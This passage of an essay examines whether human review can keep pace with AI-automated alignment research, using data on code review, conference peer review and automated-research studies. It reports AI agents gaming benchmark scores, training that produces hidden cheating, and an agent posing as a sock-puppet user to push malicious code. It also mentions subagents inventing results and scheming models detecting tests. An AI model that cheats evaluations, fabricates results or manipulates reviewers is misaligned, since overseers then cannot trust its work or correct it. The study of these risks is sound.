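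Some people at AI companies already read much less code than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects several public statements to this effect. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, described a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews check the code and people step in only by exception, and he placed Anthropic at that stage. Anthropic predicted that human review would become the bottleneck to AI development if people could not review code as fast as Claude writes it, but this applies only to a company that still requires human review. The first two statements come from individuals, and all three concern AI development in general, so they do not show what any company does with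 its alignment research.

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight well before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. The calculation above supports part of this conclusion, because coverage collapses within two years even though every unit is easy to check, taking a tenth of the effort needed to produce it.

### What software teams did when output jumped

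Nobody has published data on how much automated alignment research humans review. Software development is the nearest substitute, because AI has already multiplied programmers' output and their tools record who looked at what. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

When people still have to do some stages of the work, much of the extra output from AI never reaches the end of the process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, so that widespread private use of AI would not distort the comparison. Developers using autocomplete, interactive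 agents and autonomous agents together wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to people at the later stages, who review changes and decide what to ship. They summarise it as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces upstream and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. It is zero if the inputs only work in fixed proportions, and one in the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cotra applied to labour and computing power. At 0.25, if both inputs carry equal weight and human effort stays the same, doubling upstream output raises final output by 21%. Multiplying upstream output by ten raises final output by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing.

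The estimate is an imperfect measure of review. A release can contain more changes than before, so counting releases may miss part of the gain. Some of the extra code may also not have been worth shipping, in which case reviewers held back nothing of value. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four application marketplaces and found more new applications but no rise in their total use during the first three months. They cannot tell whether the new applications were poor or users had not found them yet. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if review were limiting how much useful software gets released.

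A company that needs the output can also relax its review requirements. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The study uses company records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost none to about 90%.

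The company met its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and because the workforce also grew, the company's total volume rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of reading increased more than the number of pull requests did.

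He et al. distinguish reviews in which a person wrote at least one comment from silent approvals, in which a person approved without commenting. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved silently stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they silently approved roughly doubled.

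These figures fit the simple model fairly well if only reviews with comments count as proper checks. With 1.5 times the reviewers, 3.1 times the volume and no change in how much each person can check, coverage should fall to 48% of its earlier level. The share of pull requests with a comment fell to about 54% of its earlier level. One company is too few to confirm the model, and a silent approval sometimes follows a careful reading. But the result suggests that reviewers' capacity for careful review did not grow when the work per person doubled, and that they coped by checking some changes less closely and others not at all.

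In the model's terms, reviewers lowered v when they ran out of time. This makes coverage easy to misreport, because a manager who asked whether a person had approved each change would have found that 68% of them still met the standard. The number of pull requests that no person had reviewed rose about ninefold, much more than the percentages suggest, because the total was growing too.

AI reviewers filled the gap, covering about 19% of pull requests before the mandate and about 84% at the end. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically. Total waiting times grew and then recovered, but only because the company had sent work around its human reviewers. He and colleagues found that changes with a written human comment never returned to their earlier speed. The slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours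 at the worst point and about 73 hours in 2026.

Code quality did not drop suddenly. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and after an AI-written change they were no more likely to submit a repair than a new feature. Both measures should have risen if fewer human reviews had let many serious bugs through. He and colleagues warn that the measures are crude and short-term, and miss defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case for AI, and developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact size of the effect on output is uncertain.

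Stable quality is probably less reassuring in alignment research than in software. Faulty code often fails in use, and somebody notices and reverses the change. A mistaken finding about whether a training method makes models honest may cause no visible failure until a company relies on it. A research team could do half as much careful review as before and see no change in any figure it tracks.

Review has thinned similarly in code from AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 in public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, which together merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. The share of pull requests that a second person reviewed held at about 80% for those without detectable AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower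 for those with AI use, but that gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally.

By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for changes without detectable AI use. If total code grew about as much as the median contributor's did, it nearly tripled, while the total number of comments rose by between 0 and 30%. Reviewers divide their attention among all the changes they receive, so more AI-written work can also reduce the scrutiny of work that people wrote themselves. This may be why the rate also fell for changes without detectable AI use. However, some of those changes may have involved AI that left no trace, which would make the two groups more alike than their labels suggest.

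The heaviest users of automation received the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. Another person reviewed about 50% of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but that share later dropped below 30%. Among repositories that were active throughout, it fell less, to a median of 40%. Between 3% and 7% of the fleet accounts' changes drew any comment on a specific line, compared with 20% to 26% for everyone else. An automated alignment researcher would be more like a fleet account than a programmer with an AI assistant.

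Other studies of open-source code find little review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review activity, and that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, and that contributors with little stake in the code got approval faster than core members. Both studies can count only recorded activity, so they would miss a maintainer who read a change carefully and merged it without writing anything.

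Some evidence, however, suggests that reviewers check AI-written changes at least as carefully as human ones, and perhaps more carefully. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five agents with human programmers and found that the work of four of them drew more comments on average than human work. He and colleagues found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes than on other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, and about 20% more time between the first human review and the merge. This is consistent with the company's falling coverage, because a reviewer can give each AI-written change slightly more attention than a comparable human one and still have too little time for all of them.

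### Review at machine-learning conferences

Peer review in machine learning is closer to alignment research than code review is, because reviewers judge experiments and claims. The main conferences require several expert reviews before accepting a paper. Their submissions have grown for years, and much of that growth came before AI could write papers, so the conferences are better evidence of how rapid growth affects reviewing than of how AI affects it.

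Submissions to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). About 20,500 people reviewed the 2025 submissions, according to the technology firm IntuitionLabs. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) have grown faster, rising 67% from 11,672 in 2025 to 19,490 in 2026, according to the certification provider AI CERTs. At that rate, submissions would double in about 16 months. ICLR (2026) reported a similar total of 19,525 valid submissions, with 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or a little over four reviews each. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), which relays an article in Nature, reviewers had five papers each and two weeks to judge them.

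Conferences still obtain several reviews for nearly every paper, so by the simplest measure they have kept up. As submissions grow, organisers recruit more reviewers, mostly from among the authors. In the model, H rises along with P and coverage stays at 100%. The strain appears in the quality of the reviews. ICLR's chairs worried that reviewers were sending in poor reviews because they were handing the job to language models. With more than 75,000 reviews, the chairs could not rely on human judgement alone to find the bad ones. They ran two detectors of AI-written text on every review and told the senior reviewers responsible for each paper which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written.

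Many submissions cited publications that did not exist, and confirming this took a lot of human work, even though the question has a clear answer. Software that compared each reference with the standard databases raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign paper. Senior reviewers checked the flagged references, then the programme chairs checked all of them again by hand, so at least three people looked at each suspect paper. ICLR's chairs believe that the final programme met the conference's usual standards, and they found that the relation between reviewers' scores and acceptances was similar to earlier years. However, they were judging their own process, in a year when a leak of reviewers' identities also disrupted it.

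AI-run research could put far more pressure on such a system. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, describes one system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or nine and a half days, and another that wrote papers for about $15 each. It concludes that AI generally produces research outputs faster than anyone can verify them. At ICLR's average of nearly four reviews per submission and five papers per reviewer, the 100 papers would occupy almost 80 reviewers for two weeks. The survey also finds that fully automated systems do not yet consistently reach the standard of major conferences, so many of these papers would fail, but reviewers would still have to read them to find out which.

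In explaining the new rules for the 2027 conference, ICLR's chairs write that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have "enough eyes" for all the work. AI adds to the problem because it can generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot verify the claims in them. At the 2026 conference, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the others at about half the rate of papers with an author among the reviewers, although some of the 20% were excellent.

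From 2027, ICLR will limit each author to 20 submissions, and each author may appear on only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. The rules provide for rejecting any excess at random. These limits slow the flow of submissions while keeping review in place, and laboratories could apply similar limits to their own agents. However, random rejection can remove a good paper as easily as a bad one.

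The limits target papers that add to the reviewing load without adding reviewers. For most of its history, peer review could grow because new authors also brought new reviewers. An automated researcher adds papers to the queue but no qualified person to read them. A laboratory that runs such researchers is like a conference where nearly every submission comes without a reviewer. It must find reviewers elsewhere or accept that people will read a shrinking share of the work.

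## Whether checking research is easier than producing it

The backlog calculation assumed that checking a week's work takes half a day, which lets five reviewers keep up with fifty researchers. If checking takes as long as the work itself, they can keep up with only five. The plan to automate alignment research therefore depends on how much easier it is to evaluate research than to produce it, and researchers have argued about this since Leike proposed the plan in 2022.

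### The argument from other fields

Leike (2022) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while he was at OpenAI. He expects AI systems to become able to do most alignment work, and he thinks evaluating work takes far less effort than producing it in most fields, probably including alignment research. If he is right, researchers who switch from producing work to evaluating it can speed up the field considerably, even if the AI is not quite as good at research as they are.

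Leike supports the claim about other fields with examples. Most computer scientists believe that for a large class of formal problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but cannot quickly find one. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Buyers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one, and companies judge how well their employees work in far less time than the work takes.

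In these cases the evaluators eventually see a result, such as a goal or a battery that runs down by noon. Evaluation is harder when they don't, as in Leike's own example of nutritional supplements. Buyers cannot tell what a pill contains without laboratory equipment, so poor products often flood the market.

In some formal problems, only one of two opposite claims is known to be easy to check. Anyone can measure a proposed delivery route to confirm that it visits every address in under 100 kilometres, but nobody knows a quick way to check the claim that no such route exists. Many safety claims are also negative, such as the claim that a model will never lie. A single prompt that makes the model lie disproves that claim, but no single observation can prove it.

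The most relevant of Leike's examples is peer review at NeurIPS. He estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, in four reviews of three hours each. Yet when NeurIPS twice had two separate committees judge the same papers, the committees agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about the same experiments. They stress that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review. Both descriptions fit the data. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, committees choosing at random would still agree on 62.5% of them, because each would reject most papers. Agreement on 77% is about two fifths of the way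 from chance to perfect agreement. At that rate, if the disagreements split evenly, each committee rejects 46% of the papers that the other accepts.

Twelve hours of review are therefore informative, though much less so than the 77% figure suggests. The review is also limited in scope, since Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not ask them to verify every line. A reviewer can decide in three hours that a paper deserves a place at a conference, but a laboratory that wants to train its next model with the paper's method needs to know whether the result is true, and that takes longer.

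Leike concedes that his examples do not prove that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He argues that if it were not, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. Human researchers would face this problem even without AI.

Leike also says the claim may fail when whoever produced the work is trying to fool the reviewer. A malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. Checking is also harder when the reviewer cannot try the work out. Nobody can safely run a program that might contain an attack, and Leike thinks it could then be easier to write the program again than to find the flaw.

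### The client who cannot tell

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expects people to do badly when they delegate intellectual work that they could not do themselves. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares them to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client knows too little to see that the request makes no sense, and the expert cannot make him understand.

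Such a client also struggles to choose an expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that managers without taste cannot hire great designers because they cannot recognise them. A laboratory that trains an AI system on human ratings has the same problem, since raters who cannot tell expert reasoning from confident nonsense will reward both. Wentworth worries most that the client may not notice that the work has failed. Engineers usually improve things by finding out what went wrong and fixing it, which the client cannot do without noticing the failure.

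Wentworth imagines a person who asks a language model whether people would be happy with the outcome of the plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal activity and correctly reports that the model is only predicting which text would usually follow such a question. Their manager concludes that the model is not trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer. None of them realizes that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes of this kind to be subtler.

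Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn the subject. Even partial knowledge helps, and he advises people who hope to delegate alignment to AI to study its hard parts themselves. Human evaluators who have kept their skills partly meet this condition. But Wentworth means skill in aligning AI significantly smarter than people, and he notes that nobody has such a system to practise on. So a team that is expert on today's models may still know too little to judge research on later ones.

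A critical reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so people can get some value from an expert whose work they could not do themselves. An AI trained to explain its answers clearly might teach the people evaluating it enough to judge those answers. But the reviewer granted that non-experts in alignment cannot easily test whether such an AI still explains well when it moves from its training examples to alignment research.

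In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traced his disagreement with fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. When a reader accused him of implying that most important properties are hard to verify, Wentworth replied that his argument needed only one such property, because people cannot safely delegate an AI system's alignment if their survival depends on a property of the system that they cannot verify. Probability supports his argument, since a team that is 99% sure of nine necessary properties and 70% sure of the tenth can be at most 70% sure of all ten.

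Leike is talking about research in general, most of which may well be easy to check, and he would have people discard any AI work they cannot rigorously evaluate. That rule protects a laboratory as long as it can do without the discarded work. Wentworth's objection applies if the laboratory needs some of that work.

Another objection came from a commenter on Leike's earlier proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, who argued that rewarding research for looking promising to a human reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Leike accepts that any measure of research quality can become unreliable if people optimize for it too hard, but he expects imperfect measures to stay useful for a while.

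### Judging the work and judging its author

Carlsmith separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader judging a string theory textbook can work through its claims, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, and can also consider the authors' reputations and the book's peer review, which is process-focused evaluation. Most real judgements mix the two. For example, a detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts he could have invented it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if Bob were superintelligent.

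Carlsmith's distinction weakens Leike's argument that anyone who thinks people could eventually solve alignment unaided must also think they can recognise good alignment research. People have learned to recognise it in the work of colleagues, whom they usually have reason to think honest. A code review that catches only innocent mistakes is good enough if the employer knows that the programmer is not hiding bugs. Reviewers often lack this knowledge about an AI author, so they have to learn more from the work itself. Carlsmith adds that experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

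Process-focused evaluation of an AI system largely means testing how its behaviour carries over from tasks that people can mark to tasks that they cannot. Researchers might train a model on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that they can still mark, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems they cannot mark. A scheming model could defeat this method by behaving well wherever it expected people to check. Carlsmith therefore puts much weight on detecting scheming, including with tools that reveal what a model is thinking or trying to do.

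Carlsmith also compares alignment research with other fields by how people evaluate work in each. In "number go up" work, which includes much of the research on making AI more capable, people mainly ask whether a score improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. These questions are less clear-cut, but experts in physics and biology have settled many of them because they can test ideas against experiments and check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

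Whether research counts as conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on the evidence available to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles normal science and even has an advantage over biology, because researchers can look inside a model, change it and repeat an experiment at the speed of a computer. He is reasonably optimistic about evaluating this kind of research. He worries more about work that nobody can test in time, such as identifying new threats, planning an overall strategy or writing a safety case. An overall safety assessment belongs at least partly in this group.

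He is somewhat reassured that poor evaluation also slows work on making AI more capable, because this gives companies a strong commercial reason to improve evaluation. He acknowledges that this reassurance is limited. A company can retry a training run that failed because of a bad evaluation, but it may not get a second attempt after relying on a flawed safety case.

### A research problem with one score

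The easiest alignment research to check should be work with a single number attached, such as the April 2026 study by Anthropic in which a weak model taught a stronger one. Its score, "performance gap recovered", has an exact definition:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

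The two researchers who reached 0.23 had tuned four of the most promising published methods. The nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, including the computing power for training. If each researcher worked seven eight-hour days at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its later study, their time cost about $16,800, so the agents achieved far more for a similar amount.

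Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two people. The agents also did worse when Anthropic prescribed a fixed sequence of steps. People contributed little to the winning idea, but how they set up the search greatly affected the results.

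Checking the score of 0.97 takes a small fraction of the effort that went into reaching it, but it doesn't show whether the method works elsewhere. Anthropic had to run new experiments to find that out. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse at coding. In the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the best method gave no significant improvement.

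Some agents also gamed the scoring, and Anthropic's researchers detected and disqualified those entries.

Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from producing ideas to evaluating them. Agents that run many cheap experiments may find by brute force what a researcher with better judgement would have tried first. That makes good ideas less scarce, but people still have to check that the experiments are sound enough to trust.

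The company also warned of an "alien science", in which models' ideas become too hard for people to verify. In this study, its researchers could still interpret what the agents had done and why. Without that understanding, they could measure a student model's accuracy just as easily, but the score would be harder to use. Scientists can often predict where a method will fail if they know why it works; otherwise they have to test it in every new setting.

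### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, the source of the example of an automated researcher's working day, covered ten alignment failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks (users tricking a model into harmful answers), prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Its checks went beyond a single score.

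For each failure, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the new method closed. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would average 60% but have a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not make up for a failure on one benchmark by excelling on the others. A separate check disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

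Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains held when they tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The selected methods also improved on the untrained model in almost every condition of Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

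These results address doubts about crisp tasks better than the April study could. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gain did not carry over to other tests. Most of the protection against misleading results thus came from people's decisions before the run about which benchmarks to use and which to hide. Reviewing the research afterwards took little effort because people had already put a lot of effort into designing the tests.

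The comparison with human researchers needs more caution. The 28 researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to outscore the best human idea. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, which did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

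One chart in Anthropic's public summary shows agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closing 20%, which is the average for six researchers' methods. According to the text above the chart, Claude's best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, a far smaller difference, though Anthropic does not regard this as a direct comparison. Both comparisons come from the same experiment, but a reader who remembered only the chart would overestimate how far the best researchers had fallen behind. Someone still has to decide which comparison matters, even when the results are measurable.

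Chen and colleagues published the study under two titles. The title on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog says that automated researchers "can reliably mitigate alignment failures". The preprint, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. The blog version also says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works", whereas the preprint contrasts benchmarks chosen in advance with open-ended human judgement, without calling the benchmarks objective. The preprint's wording is more accurate, since fallible people chose the benchmarks.

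Chen and colleagues warn in their preprint that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Their benchmarks and audits only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They checked general abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have harmed other abilities unnoticed. They also say that their 28 researchers may not represent the strongest in the field. An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, none of which were among the methods they reported. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined agents might manipulate the evaluation itself.

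### Open questions, graded by people who had answered them

Neither Anthropic study shows whether people can judge AI research when there is no score. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

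They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, studied how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other, mostly by University of Toronto researchers, was about AI models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from what such a model expects. The original authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches.

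Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, processors for experiments and access to the open web. It was told to produce a paper worthy of a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

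They still rejected both papers. On a scale of one to six, the paper on personas received a two and the paper on tables a one, and both graders were confident in their scores. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called the agent's choices of experiment "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the tables paper, objected to its main inference. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen compared this to proof by example. Both graders complained of poorly justified data and of writing that hid what the agent had done.

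The agents had settled too early. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. The other agent gave up its initial hypotheses after small experiments and wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not work. The AI reviewers they consulted raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders, but listed them among minor complaints. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never started over.

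Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because the grading took experts days. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), the team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. At $150 an hour, that reading would cost at least $15,000. The two graded runs together used less than $3,000 in model credits, but that figure excludes processor costs, and the hundred hours may include time spent on logs from earlier trial runs.

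Africa and Nguyen did not need the logs to reject the papers. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to learn why the agents had failed and whether they had behaved honestly. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation. They found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented a result, but the main agent caught all five before they reached the final papers. They also found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to make their papers more convincing. For this kind of research, examining the process cost more than examining the output, and several times as much as the models that did the work.

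The experiment covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Several members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team reran one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, but could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities on advanced AI research. A better agent might do well on the same questions, so the results are stronger evidence about how much work expert grading takes than about what AI will be able to do.

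### What a sound check costs

| Claim | What a sound check takes | Cost compared with producing the work |
|---|---|---|
| A method reaches a stated score | Running it again | A small fraction |
| The method works in other settings | A new experiment in each setting, up to a trial in production | Grows with the number of settings |
| A paper answers an open question | Days of work by someone who knows that question | Small for a person with that knowledge, otherwise close to doing the research |
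| Code from an untrusted author hides no attack | Careful review without running the code | Possibly more than writing it again, in Leike's view |
| A body of results shows that the next model is safe | Judgement, with no decisive test in advance | Not measured in these studies |

The row on open questions shows how Leike and Wentworth can both be partly right. Africa and Nguyen needed far less time to judge a paper than to write one, as Leike would expect. They could do this because they had already done the research, as Wentworth would expect. Suppose that learning a question well enough to judge answers to it takes 500 hours, and that grading each paper takes another 16. Checking then takes 516 hours if agents write one paper on the question, but only 21 hours per paper if they write 100.

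The effort of learning a subject therefore matters less when agents produce many results on questions their reviewers already understand. Reviewers have to make that effort again each time the agents move to a new question, which fast agents may do often. A laboratory can keep checking easy by assigning its agents to subjects its staff know, but it gives up some of the speed and range it wanted from the agents. It also has to let its experts keep doing some research themselves, or their knowledge will fall behind the research they check.

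Expert judgement still worked in 2026 on the two open-ended papers. The graders gave specific reasons, which the logs largely supported. But both papers were fairly easy to judge, since Kirgis and colleagues describe them as unambiguously poor. If an agent chose better data and wrote more clearly, its paper would be much harder to judge, even if the conclusion were just as wrong.

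## Which errors human reviewers are likely to miss

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three ways a laboratory could fail after handing alignment research to AI agents, and their argument covers only the third. The agents could sabotage the research. They could fail to find a way to align the next system, in which case the laboratory would know it had failed. Or they could work honestly but produce a convincing safety assessment that contains a serious mistake, and the laboratory would deploy a misaligned system believing it was safe.

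### Why mistakes can survive review

Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable system is aligned, because that would mean giving it the chance to do serious harm and watching what it did. For an overall safety assessment, researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as a model's answers in an honesty test, signs in its internal activity, or the effect of a technique on a weaker model. Someone then has to judge how far each result applies to the real system.

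Someone also has to combine results that share methods and assumptions, and decide which lines of research deserve more work. Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic errors in such judgements, and cite the luminiferous aether as an example. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through this medium, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905.

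Physicists were collectively wrong about the aether for decades, but they eventually discovered the error, and believing in it for another 18 years did little harm. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing usually corrects a science, and that it works better in physics than in psychology, where tests are less conclusive. In alignment, the conclusive test is deployment itself. A laboratory whose assessment was too optimistic would learn this from what the system did, and by then the harm could be catastrophic.

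The claim about human judgement is the least secure premise. The aether example shows that experts can share an error, but not how often alignment researchers do. Measuring how often they do would require research questions with known answers, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished projects that a model has not seen.

If people misjudge this kind of work, their errors affect both the ratings that train the agents and the later reviews of what the agents produce, so the agents may learn the same mistakes that reviewers share. Human research contains such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they should be harder to spot in AI research: the agents are trained for approval, they make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, their results are correlated, they produce a large volume of work, and they make arguments that people cannot follow.

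### Training for approval

Companies train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. This training reduces the mistakes that raters notice but leaves many of those they overlook.

Suppose 100 AI-written papers contain 10 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. The reviewers catch 11 mistakes and miss 9. Now suppose training removes the same share of each kind of mistake that reviewers catch, leaving one obvious mistake and eight subtle ones. Reviewers then catch 2.5 mistakes on average and miss 6.5. They find 77% fewer mistakes than before but miss only 28% fewer, so the papers have improved much less than they seem to have. If three of the nine obvious mistakes that training removed came back as subtle ones, reviewers would miss about as many as they did before training.

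Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, uses a simple mathematical model to show how training could cause a system to switch from open to hidden cheating. When the system is not confident that it can solve a task, penalizing detected cheating causes this switch if hiding the cheating leaves the system better off than either taking the penalty or working honestly. Rewarding the system for admitting that it cannot solve a task does not always cause the switch.

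Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human ratings and now heads the Alignment Research Center, made a stronger claim in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends only on raters overlooking things, whereas Christiano thinks the models themselves come to pursue high scores. According to the summary that he and Wiblin published with the text, current training produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get those scores. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

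If he is right, an agent may try to influence the reviewer as well as do the research. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports one of his examples, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, and the software's maintainer stood in its way. The agent then created a second persona, posing as a user of the software, to try to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. A reviewer of AI research has much the same job as the maintainer, since both must decide whether to accept an agent's contribution.

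In one experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The result supports Christiano's view that a habit of chasing scores can grow into something worse, but also suggests that better training tasks reduce the danger.

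More reviewer time helps if reviewers look in ways that the raters did not. A reviewer who has a day can find errors that a rater missed in ten minutes. This advantage shrinks once the laboratory trains on those longer reviews. Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmarks were informative because the agents never optimised for them, and a laboratory could keep some of its review methods out of training for the same reason.

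### Mistakes that do not look human

Reviewers know from experience which mistakes careless colleagues make, but AI agents can make mistakes that no colleague would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model under test may read the file name, identify the test's purpose, and behave well for that reason.

Some mistakes take seconds to fix once somebody thinks of them. After the first discovery, more time helps a great deal because reviewers can add the mistake to a checklist and look for it every time. The first discovery is harder because reviewers have to examine things that seem too trivial to matter.

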